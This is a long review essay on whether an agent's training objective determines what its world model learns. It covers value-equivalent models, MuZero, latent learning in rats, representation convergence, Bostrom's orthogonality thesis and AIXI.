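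They trained a model of this kind on Four Rooms, a small grid in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. In the model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. These errors cancelled out, so the model still gave every policy the right value. Such a model contains false information as well as gaps, and its errors might no longer cancel out under a new reward.

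### When a model is too small for everything

The robot in the lamp example could easily have stored the colour, but leaving things out has a clearer benefit when a model can't hold everything. The 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues gives an example with three states, which we can picture as a canteen, an office and a storeroom. The robot gets a point for each step that ends in the canteen, and it always returns there from the other two rooms. In the canteen it chooses between actions A and B.

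The model can store only one number per action, the chance of going to the office, and must split the remaining probability equally between the canteen and the storeroom. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, sets this number to make the observed movements as probable as possible. The value-based method sets it to minimize the error in the value calculation.

| Next room | Canteen | Office | Storeroom |
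|---|---|---|---|
| Action A, true chances | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Action A, maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Action A, value-based | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Action B, true chances and both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Action A is better, because it keeps the robot in the canteen 60% of the time. The maximum-likelihood model puts that chance at 30%, so a robot that plans with it chooses B. The value-based model is less accurate about the office, but a robot that plans with it chooses A.

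If the robot gets its points in the office instead, the result reverses. Action A is still better, since it leads to the office 40% of the time and B only 20%. The maximum-likelihood model predicts both probabilities correctly, so the robot chooses A. The value-based model predicts that A never leads there, so the robot chooses B. When a model has limited capacity, leaving things out can improve performance on the goal it was trained for but make the model less useful for other goals.

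Grimm and colleagues found the same benefit in larger environments. They collected data from random actions in Catch, a 250-state game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, and in a 68-state version of Four Rooms. They limited the models' capacity by forcing each prediction through a small number of intermediate categories. They also trained small neural networks on cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Value-based models generally produced better policies than maximum-likelihood ones, especially when capacity was smallest. Each environment had only one reward, so the experiments did not test how well a model learned for one reward would work for another.

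### What MuZero's model predicts

The best-known agent with a model of this type is MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which matched its play at chess, Go and shogi without using the rules to look ahead. MuZero's model has three parts:

- The representation function turns an observation into an internal state, which is a list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
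- The prediction function takes an internal state, and estimates its value and the probability of choosing each action.

During training, the model follows a sequence of actions that the agent really took. At each step, training compares the model's predictions with the reward the agent received, an estimate of the return from that point, and how often the agent's search tried each action. Training does not require the model's internal state to match the next image, so if the lamp's colour never affected these three quantities, the model could lose that information.

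The 2021 paper by Grimm and colleagues connects this training to value equivalence. Under a smoothness assumption, reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss also limits the model's error in value, but only for the policy that collected the data. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires a model that gives the right values for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. When they also trained MuZero on the values of its own past policies, its median score on 57 Atari games improved slightly.

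In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how well the model works for other policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The versions they used involve no chance, so they could compare the reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the reward those actions earned.

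For the agent's own policy, the model's predictions were almost perfect one step ahead, but errors grew over longer horizons, which the researchers tested up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. The model was less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent with such a model may not recognise a better policy when its search finds one.

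MuZero's search normally concentrates on actions that the agent already favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and made the search rely on the model, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It had some success in Cart Pole, but far less than a search that used the true rules. The guidance therefore also keeps the search in areas where the model is accurate.

A new goal usually requires a new policy, so a model that is accurate only near the old policy will be a poor basis for the new one. But the study doesn't show whether the model is inaccurate about unusual actions because its training targets were narrow or because the agent rarely took those actions. A model trained to reconstruct images from the same experience might also be inaccurate about those actions, and He and colleagues leave that comparison to future research.

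*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses like MuZero's can also cause a model that predicts random outcomes to learn the wrong predictions, even with enough data. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and the next state is worth 10 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 7. The loss adds the squared error in this average to the variance of the values that the model predicts. A model that predicts the true probabilities gets the average right, but its predicted values have a variance of 21. A model that always predicts an imaginary state worth 7 has neither error nor variance, so minimizing the loss favors that model.

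This may do no harm for the original goal, because Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a model without randomness can be enough to predict values one step ahead. But if the robot is later rewarded for reporting failed pushes, it will need to know that the door sometimes stays shut. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of the variance.

### New levels and new tasks

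*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero in new surroundings and with new goals. The new surroundings came from Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they hadn't seen. MuZero averaged 0.50 on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible score to 1 for the highest, while a similar agent without a model averaged 0.36.

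Extra training targets raised MuZero's score a good deal, to 0.57 when it also reconstructed images and to 0.64 when it predicted its own future internal states. In the game Chaser, the ordinary model soon lost track of the character's exact position when it looked ahead, but the model with reconstruction could follow it for several steps. The character's position matters for the score, so reward-based training had left out information that was useful even for the original goal.

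The experiments on new goals used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agents practised either 10 or 45 tasks before trying new ones.

| Agent | Success on training tasks | New tasks, before practice | New tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, 10 tasks | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| With reconstruction, 10 tasks | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| MuZero, 45 tasks | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
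| With reconstruction, 45 tasks | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Adding reconstruction made almost no difference on the new tasks before practice. This is evidence against the idea that performance dropped on those tasks because the model was too specialised. Anand and colleagues suggest that training on task-specific signals may give too much weight to features that matter for the old tasks, but if that caused the drop, reconstruction should have helped.

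Their other explanations are at least as plausible. The agents had collected their experience while pursuing the old tasks, so they may never have seen what the new ones required. They also had to work out the new reward, which they couldn't infer from even a perfect model of the arm's movements. With practice, the agents learned the new tasks faster than agents starting from scratch, so some of their knowledge carried over.

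### A direct test of what one reward stores

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) tests the effect of the training target with less interference from these other causes. Vakalis generated images from four slowly changing quantities and added a much more conspicuous distraction, then trained a model similar to DreamerV3 to reconstruct the images and also to predict a target from its code for the current image. Vakalis then measured how much of the variation in the four quantities a simple calculation could recover from the code.

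The calculation recovered about 10% of the variation when the target was a single number, a weighted sum of the four quantities, and 76.5% when the target was all four quantities. As the target went from one to four independent numbers, the model stored a matching number of the quantities. Giving a single target more weight in training didn't make the model store more quantities. The result closely parallels the theorem about value equivalence, in which each independent function adds a constraint on the model.

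The effect disappeared in another environment, where all four quantities were easy to see in every image. Training on reconstruction alone made the model store all four, and training on reward added nothing. An agent trained with a single value target also earned at least 90% as much reward as one trained with a full set. The information a reward leaves out therefore matters only if no other part of the training supplies it. Vakalis used small artificial environments. A single reward that isn't a simple weighted sum might also make a model store more than one quantity.

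Predicting less does not always help with the original goal either. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) describes a robot controller whose world model ran fastest when it predicted only value, but it predicted value more accurately when it also predicted future states. This agrees with the results on new Procgen levels. The trade-off is strongest when the model is too small. If the model has spare capacity but little experience to learn from, extra predictions can improve performance on the goal.

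### Models meant for many goals

Many researchers now want models that aren't tied to one task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent acquire reusable knowledge about objects, physics and the effects of actions, and adapt it to each task. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a model that an agent can reuse for a new goal without relearning how the environment works. But the tutorial also describes compact representations that keep "task-relevant structure" and discard irrelevant details. Reusing a model and discarding irrelevant details conflict in the lamp example, because the colour is irrelevant to one task and essential to the other.

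A model trained without reward can have gaps too. In a separate experiment, Vakalis gave each episode a hidden coefficient that governed how one part of the observations changed over time. A simple calculation on pairs of successive observations could recover it well. Models trained only to predict the next piece of the observations didn't store it in any form that the tests could detect, probably because knowing it would have reduced their loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added the coefficient as a training target, the same kind of model learned it, although one of the two training runs needed a much higher weight on that target. The analysis, which Vakalis calls exploratory, suggests that a model trained on prediction tends to learn whatever most reduces its prediction error, which may not be what a later goal requires.

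Some designs keep a broad model and restrict only the part that each task uses. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) uses a mask to select the smallest part of the state that is sufficient for each task. For the robot with the lamp, the mask would hide the colour for the first reward and reveal it for the second. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) separates the prediction of reward from the reconstruction of observations. Its reward predictor uses only certain symbolic parts of the state, and the model can adapt without further experience to new rewards that depend on the same symbols. If the designer hasn't provided a symbol for colour, the model still can't adapt to the second reward.

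*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) gives another reason for separating facts from values. In its method, a world model predicts what an action will change, and a separate critic estimates how much the result is worth. As the policy improves, the same result can become more valuable because the agent can do more with it. A robot that has just learned to open doors should value a key more highly, although the key has not changed. The method's main tests used one language model in two text-based environments, so they are only weak evidence of how well this separation works elsewhere.

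A broad model is also not always worth learning. *World Action Planner* (2026) compares planning with a reusable model to imitating an expert. It proves that the reusable model is better when the number of tasks is large relative to the size of each task, and that imitation is better when there are few tasks and many states. The proof uses cases where the environment's dynamics are trivial and the planner's only advantage is that it can calculate the reward for any task. Likewise, a robot whose model includes the lamp would gain nothing from it until the robot was told that green now earns points.

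## Do different objectives lead to different knowledge?

If an agent learned about the lamp before anyone rewarded it for doing so, it would have to learn from something other than that reward. Psychologists found almost a century ago that rats can learn this way.

### Rats in a maze without food

In 1929, Blodgett let rats run through a maze that at first contained no food. Some of them first found food at the end on the third day and others on the seventh, and in both groups the number of wrong turns dropped sharply soon afterwards. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik followed with a similar experiment in 1930, which the University of Central Florida's *Psych in Real Life* describes. They used three groups of hungry rats:

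- One group found food at the end of the maze every day.
- One group never found any.
- One group found none for ten days, then found food from day 11 onwards.

Each rat ran the maze once a day. On day 12, the rats that had found food only once did as well as those that had found it every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. One meal can't have taught them the whole maze, because the rats that ate from the start improved only gradually. Tolman concluded that the late-fed rats had already formed a "cognitive map" but had no reason to use it until they found food. He called this latent learning, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*.

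These rats were hungry throughout, so the experiment changed what the maze contained rather than what the rats wanted. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to a change of goal. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across in a maze. When the experimenters returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to where the food or water was.

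Psychologists who believed that all learning needs reinforcement replied that a rat may be rewarded even in a maze without food, for example by the chance to explore or by being released at the end. Sutton's remark that we don't know what our rewards are would apply to rats too. Their explanation is hard to rule out, but it doesn't restore a close link between reward and knowledge, because whatever the rats were after during the first ten days, they learned enough to find food efficiently later.

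Researchers have also disagreed about which parts of the brain latent learning depends on. Kimble and Greene reported in 1968 that latent learning was absent in rats with damage to the hippocampus, a region that stores memories of particular events. In 1982, Kimble and other colleagues found evidence of it in such rats. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that memory of particular events contributes to some forms of latent learning, but perhaps not all.

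### What people keep in mind when they plan

People can look at a whole maze and still plan with only part of it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that a planner chooses a simplified version of the task, which they call a construal. In outline, the value of a construal c is

U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the plan the person makes using the construal, U is how well that plan works in the real maze, and C is the effort of keeping the construal in mind, which grows with the number of obstacles the construal includes.

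Suppose keeping an obstacle in mind carries a penalty of 1. A planner who forgot a wall across the direct route would take six extra steps, so including that wall has a net value of 6 − 1 = 5. A wall in a far corner doesn't affect any sensible route, so including it has a net value of −1. If the destination moves to that corner, the second wall may matter more than the first.

In the experiments, people navigated mazes on a grid and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, a planner should include, and they remembered those obstacles better. The whole maze was visible, so this selection can't be due to what people could see.

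A construal saves effort only if a person can choose it without first working out every possible plan. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette et al., 2026) describes a way to do this. Its model starts to simulate a plan, checks the part of the scene that the simulation is about to reach, and adds an object to its representation only if the object seems relevant. The model makes useful predictions while storing only a small subset of the objects.

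This method suits a planner that can look again, because ignoring the wall in the corner does little harm if the maze is still visible when the destination changes. The rats had to rely on memory, and they evidently remembered more than their behaviour required at the time. A person's current goal can therefore determine what they use in a plan without determining everything they know.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

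Artificial agents allow a cleaner test of what one reward can produce than animals do, because no experimenter can remove an animal's instincts and other motives. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own movement. In a simulated copy of a real house, an agent had to reach a point such as "five metres north and two metres west of the start". It earned reward for getting closer and for arriving. The researchers gave it a general-purpose memory but no map, and they used no auxiliary loss in training.

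In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their efficiency score, which compares each path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it at the end of a trip into a second agent, which then made the same trip. The second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency and took shortcuts that the first had never taken. Not all of that improvement came from the memory, since a second agent with an empty memory scored only about 13 points lower. The copied memory was just as useful for the return trip, which suggests that it held more than a list of turns.

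The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the trained agents' memory. Its plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent that they had moved along the same path. This is the best evidence so far for Sutton's claim that an agent will develop a model because it needs one to get reward, since these agents learned only from reward, without the reconstruction loss that DreamerV3 had.

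When an agent walked into a dead end and came back, the map in its memory was later less accurate for that detour than for the rest of the path. This helps explain the shortcuts, but it would be a disadvantage if the agent later had to fetch something from the dead end. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the maps depend on the task. That is plausible, but they trained agents on only one task. An agent rewarded for exploring the whole house might remember detours better, or this type of memory might lose them regardless of the reward.

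Their other experiments show that the same goal can lead to different knowledge. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths, and it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. They also found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera, perhaps because an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them. What an agent learns seems to depend as much on what its environment and senses make necessary as on what it is rewarded for.

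### Objects that were never a goal

Lampinen and colleagues built a closer counterpart to the rat experiments. Their agents moved through mazes of small rooms, seeing only the five-by-five grid of squares around them. Each maze contained 20 objects, 15 of which served as goals during training. The other five never did, although the agents often passed them. The researchers chose a different five in each maze, so no type of object was always left out.

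After training, the agents were good at reaching the 15 practised goals, even from new starting points. They were much worse at reaching the other five, and some of their successes probably came from wandering until they found the object. The agents trained on reward also had to reconstruct their images and text, so they could not ignore the five unpractised objects during training. But reconstruction requires an agent only to encode what is in front of it now, not to remember in a later episode how to get back to it.

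Another experiment shows the failure more precisely. Researchers trained a language model on 4,096 secret codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. Some training documents defined a code, and others used it to encode a message. For some codes, certain symbols appeared only in the definition. The trained model could recite the definitions, and it could encode those symbols correctly if the definition was in its prompt. Without the definition there, its success rate on them was close to zero.

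The model had therefore learned the necessary facts in a form it could recite but not use for encoding. Under a theorem about the information in a policy, this could count as knowledge, but the model couldn't use it for a slightly different task. A model that learns "Plato taught Aristotle" but can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?" has the same problem.

When the researchers supplied the relevant earlier document along with some irrelevant ones, performance on the code problem became very good. They chose the document themselves, so the experiment does not show how a model would find it. The model also needed training examples that gave it practice at using information in its context. Without them, it solved only about 6% of the code problems and 12% of the reversed questions. In the mazes, supplying earlier episodes helped, but the agents were still far worse at reaching the five unpractised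 objects than the practised ones.

These failures don't always occur. If most birds in the training data have wings, a model can often infer that eagles have wings without having read it, because it has learned other associations between eagles and birds. Lampinen and colleagues claim only that training on one task often fails to make specific facts available for a sufficiently different one. The maze experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the goal, because an agent also gets closer to an object when it is trying to reach it.

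### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether predicting everything that happens is a broad enough objective to avoid these gaps. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

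They then gave the model some further training to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The model predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

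The test is harder than it looks because the planets' positions contain almost no information about their masses. A heavy planet and a light one at the same distance from the sun accelerate equally, so nobody could work out the force on a planet from its orbit without knowing its mass. The comparison model that recovered the right law had access to the masses. Acceleration would have been a fairer target. This objection is weaker for our own solar system, where the researchers showed the model 1% of the true forces and it still predicted the rest poorly.

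Their experiment with the board game Othello avoids this problem. They labelled each board position 0 or 1 at random and trained models on a small number of games with these labels. A model that bases its predictions on the board should predict the same label for two games that lead to the same board, and should often predict different labels for different boards. On a measure of how well models tell boards apart, where 1 is perfect, a transformer without earlier training scored 0.84, but one first trained to predict moves scored only 0.62.

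Learning to predict moves had made the model more likely to treat different boards alike, and it did so more often when the boards allowed the same legal moves. Only the legal moves matter for predicting a legal next move, so this resembles the model that ignores the lamp's colour because colour doesn't affect the reward. However, two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later, so a good predictor can't discard the difference entirely. That may be why Li and colleagues could find a representation of the board inside an Othello model and change the model's predictions by altering it. The model can store the board and still rely mainly on legal moves when it learns something new.

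*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the failure with planets. The earlier model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

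The model still didn't learn Newton's law well until they changed how much of the past it could see. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model that sees only two positions can calculate the first two terms directly, but it has to work out the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses.

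The researchers looked for both kinds of information inside the models, using simple calculations to recover the force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Positions the model can see | Variation in force recovered | Variation in ellipse recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Both models had the same objective and learned from the same simulated orbits, so the difference must come from how much history each was given. The model with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so better predictions don't necessarily indicate better knowledge of the underlying law. If the training data had included spacecraft firing their engines, an ellipse would no longer have been enough to predict their paths, and even the model with 100 positions might have had to represent forces.

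### The case for convergence

The evidence so far suggests that networks learn whatever solution their training makes convenient. But in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, data and types of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks gradually recover the world that casts them.

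A network represents each image or sentence as a list of numbers. These numbers aren't directly comparable between networks, so the researchers compared which items each network places close together. For each of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures.

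Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 vision models with varied designs, objectives and training data, and found that models that did well on more tasks resembled one another more closely.

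"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. First, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Second, networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size. The third reason, which concerns objectives most directly, draws on the contravariance principle of the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, which holds that a hard goal has fewer solutions than an easy one. A network that must do a hundred things therefore has fewer ways to succeed than one that must do ten.

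The principle is convincing when the ten tasks are among the hundred, because every extra requirement can only rule solutions out. But two networks with different sets of a hundred tasks could still end up with different solutions. One robot might have a hundred goals that depend on where things are, while another has a hundred that depend on the colours of lamps. Few solutions would work for each robot, but they might not be the same solutions. The argument needs the further assumption that most tasks depend on the same facts.

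The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, would give a reason for that assumption. According to the hypothesis, most of the detail in a physical system has no effect on anything far away, and a short summary captures the part that does. A litre of air contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on the rest of a room depends almost entirely on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth expects many kinds of minds to learn roughly the same summaries, because most goals require them.

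This is a good explanation of why people and machines might both have a concept of temperature, but a less persuasive argument that they will know the same things. The words on the noticeboard in the passage could affect people all over the building, yet a robot that collects cans still has no use for them. Two agents could divide the world into the same kinds of objects and learn very different facts about them.

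Huh and colleagues similarly limit their argument to systems that must do many things well, and they say that a specialised system may find shortcuts "detached from reality". An agent with a single reward isn't necessarily specialised in this sense. If collecting pebbles requires navigation, persuasion and engineering, the pebble collector must perform many tasks and may have few solutions available. But if its environment offers an easy way to get pebbles, the convergence argument gives no reason to expect it to learn anything else.

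They also prove a form of convergence for an idealised world. The proof concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. For two events a and b, such a network learns to make their similarity equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.05 / 0.01), or log 5. If photographs and captions both record every event without loss, the events have the same probabilities in each, so networks trained on either learn the same similarities. The proof varies the type of input but not the type of objective, so it doesn't show that networks with different objectives converge.

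### How much do networks really agree?

Several papers from 2026 question the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can appear more similar even when they have nothing in common. Some measures of similarity give higher scores when networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks, which have more pairs to compare, have more chances of a high score by luck.

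They corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counting only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. On one measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure that counts shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

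In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this agreement is coarse. The ten nearest pictures out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1%, and they may be nearest only because the collection contains nothing more similar. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the car's caption with one about the same make.

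When they increased the collection to 15 million pairs, the share of matching neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, whatever its size, agreement hardly changed. So vision and language models agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole difference.

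They also checked whether the trend continues for newer language models. Agreement with vision models has levelled off as scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge have risen, but the trend partly continues on the older tests of language prediction and common sense.

Other critics question what similarity between networks' representations would show. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network responds the same way to horses and to cows on a dark night, its response might represent horses, or anything that is either a horse or a cow in the dark. Statistical similarity between two networks can't settle which of these the response represents. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have similar representations but sees no good reason to say that they are converging on an underlying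 reality.

These criticisms weaken the claim that all capable networks are approaching one complete model of the world, but they don't refute the more modest finding that networks trained in different ways often learn similar broad categories. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds that reporting only the best match between layers hides where in the networks the similarity occurs.

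### Separating the objective from everything else

Comparing vision models with each other isolates the effect of the objective better than comparing a vision model with a language model, because those two differ in their input as well as their objective. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. Some were trained to name the object in a picture, some to match pictures with captions, and some to solve puzzles made from the pictures alone, such as filling in missing parts.

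The models grouped mainly by objective, with no obvious grouping by size or design. Objective also most influenced whether two models that were relatively similar on one set of images were relatively similar on another. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, many pairs of models had quite different representations even though both models were accurate. This counts against the idea that networks must arrive at a single solution to succeed, at least on images with many clues.

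But the models' objectives were correlated with their training data. For example, only models trained to match pictures with captions had learned from the largest collections, and all the models trained on one large labelled collection had learned to name objects. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this may confound the comparison. An apparent effect of the objective could partly come from the images.

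Koepke and colleagues provide some evidence that the type of input matters more than the objective. They compared DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, with the vision half of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Even when neighbours could come from millions of pictures, pairs of models with the same type of input, including these two, shared between 35% and 62% of them. Pairs of vision and language models shared almost none. So two networks that both took pictures as input had much of their fine structure in common, despite quite different objectives. Both objectives are broad, though, so the result may not apply to a narrow reward.

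The experiments on trained systems differ a great deal in what they hold fixed:

| Experiment | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues, one house or many | Training environment | Navigation goal |
| Lampinen and colleagues, mazes | Whether an object had been a goal | Agent and maze |
| Vafa and colleagues, Othello | Whether the model had first learned to predict moves | Type of network and later task |
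| Liu and colleagues, orbits | Length of history the model could see | Data and objective |
| Huh and colleagues, 78 vision models | Objective, data, design and size | Type of input |
| Ciernik and colleagues, 64 vision models | Objective, data, design and size | Type of input |
| Vakalis, hidden quantities | Number of quantities in the training target | Images and type of network |

Only the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Vakalis hold the data fixed, and only Vakalis also changes the objective. Vakalis's results on hidden quantities are therefore the most direct evidence here that the objective can determine what a network learns. None of the studies of large vision and language models in the debate about convergence isolates the effect of the objective as well.

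A clean comparison is harder for an agent that acts, because the reward also affects what the agent sees, as with MuZero. Researchers could separate the two effects by training two agents with different rewards on the same recorded experience. They could also let each agent learn from the other's recordings, to test whether the gaps in its knowledge disappear when it sees what the other saw.

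## Can the goal be replaced while the knowledge stays fixed?

If two agents with different rewards learn different things from the same recordings, that may seem to refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It doesn't, because the thesis is not about how agents acquire their knowledge. People easily confuse three claims:

- More or less any goal could be combined with more or less any level of intelligence.
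- Training on any goal would give an agent the same knowledge.
- Someone can change a trained agent's goal without any loss of knowledge or skill.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal.

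If a robot trained to collect cans and a robot trained to collect umbrellas learned completely different maps of the same building, then training on different goals would have produced different knowledge. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because it requires only that an excellent can collector and an excellent umbrella collector can both exist. It could be true even if training an agent to count sand never made it intelligent, as long as someone could build an intelligent sand counter in another way. And even if training on every goal produced the same knowledge, a trained agent's goal might be so mixed up with its skills that nobody could change one without damaging the other.

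Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by pointing to an ideal agent called AIXI.

### An ideal agent with a separate goal

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI as a combination of a universal method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions. The predictor considers every computer program that could be producing the agent's observations and rewards. It discards the programs that contradict what has happened so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. If two programs both fit the history and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.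 In outline, the agent then follows

π* = the policy π that maximises the sum over programs q of 2^(−length of q) × G(π, q)

where G(π, q) is the total reward that π would earn if q were the true environment.

The goal enters this formula only through G, so replacing total reward with another measure of success leaves the weights unchanged. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make this replacement for general utility functions that depend on the agent's whole history. AIXI is therefore a clear theoretical example of an agent whose goal can be replaced.

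The assumption of unlimited computation makes this separation possible. AIXI never has to decide which hypotheses to consider or which details to remember, so its goal has no influence on how it interprets an observation. No real machine can work this way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no finite computation can even approximate AIXI in its standard form. Hutter describes a limited version whose computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, where l is the maximum length of a program and t is the time allowed for each. Even if programs are limited to 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰.

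Replacing the goal takes some care even in theory. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Wyeth and Hutter point out that anyone who defines a new utility function must therefore choose how to interpret the missing predictions. In their example, one action always earns 1 point at each step. Another earns 2, but at each step there is a 50% chance that the environment breaks off before the points arrive. Points from the first step are weighted by 1/2, those from the second by 1/4, and so on. If breaking off means death, the safe action is worth 1 in total and the risky one 2/3. If the agent instead ignores the missing predictions and rescales the remaining probabilities, the risky action is worth 2 and is the better choice.

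AIXI is also a counterexample to the claim that every goal leads to the same knowledge. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), such an agent learns to predict the parts of its environment that it sees, but it may not explore enough to learn about the rest. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives an example in which an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and one button always gives it half a point. A second button gives nothing until some unknown moment, and one point every time after that.

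If the second button has started to give reward, switching to it gains an extra 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 points. If it hasn't, a test loses half a point. Leaving aside the value of later tests, a test is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than 0.5 / 5.5, or about 9%. After enough failures, an ideal reward maximiser will stop testing and may never find out that the button now works.

*AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge-seeking agents, which make predictions in the same way but get utility from reducing their own uncertainty. Such an agent would have a reason to keep testing the button. The two agents' goals lead them to make different observations, even though they would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

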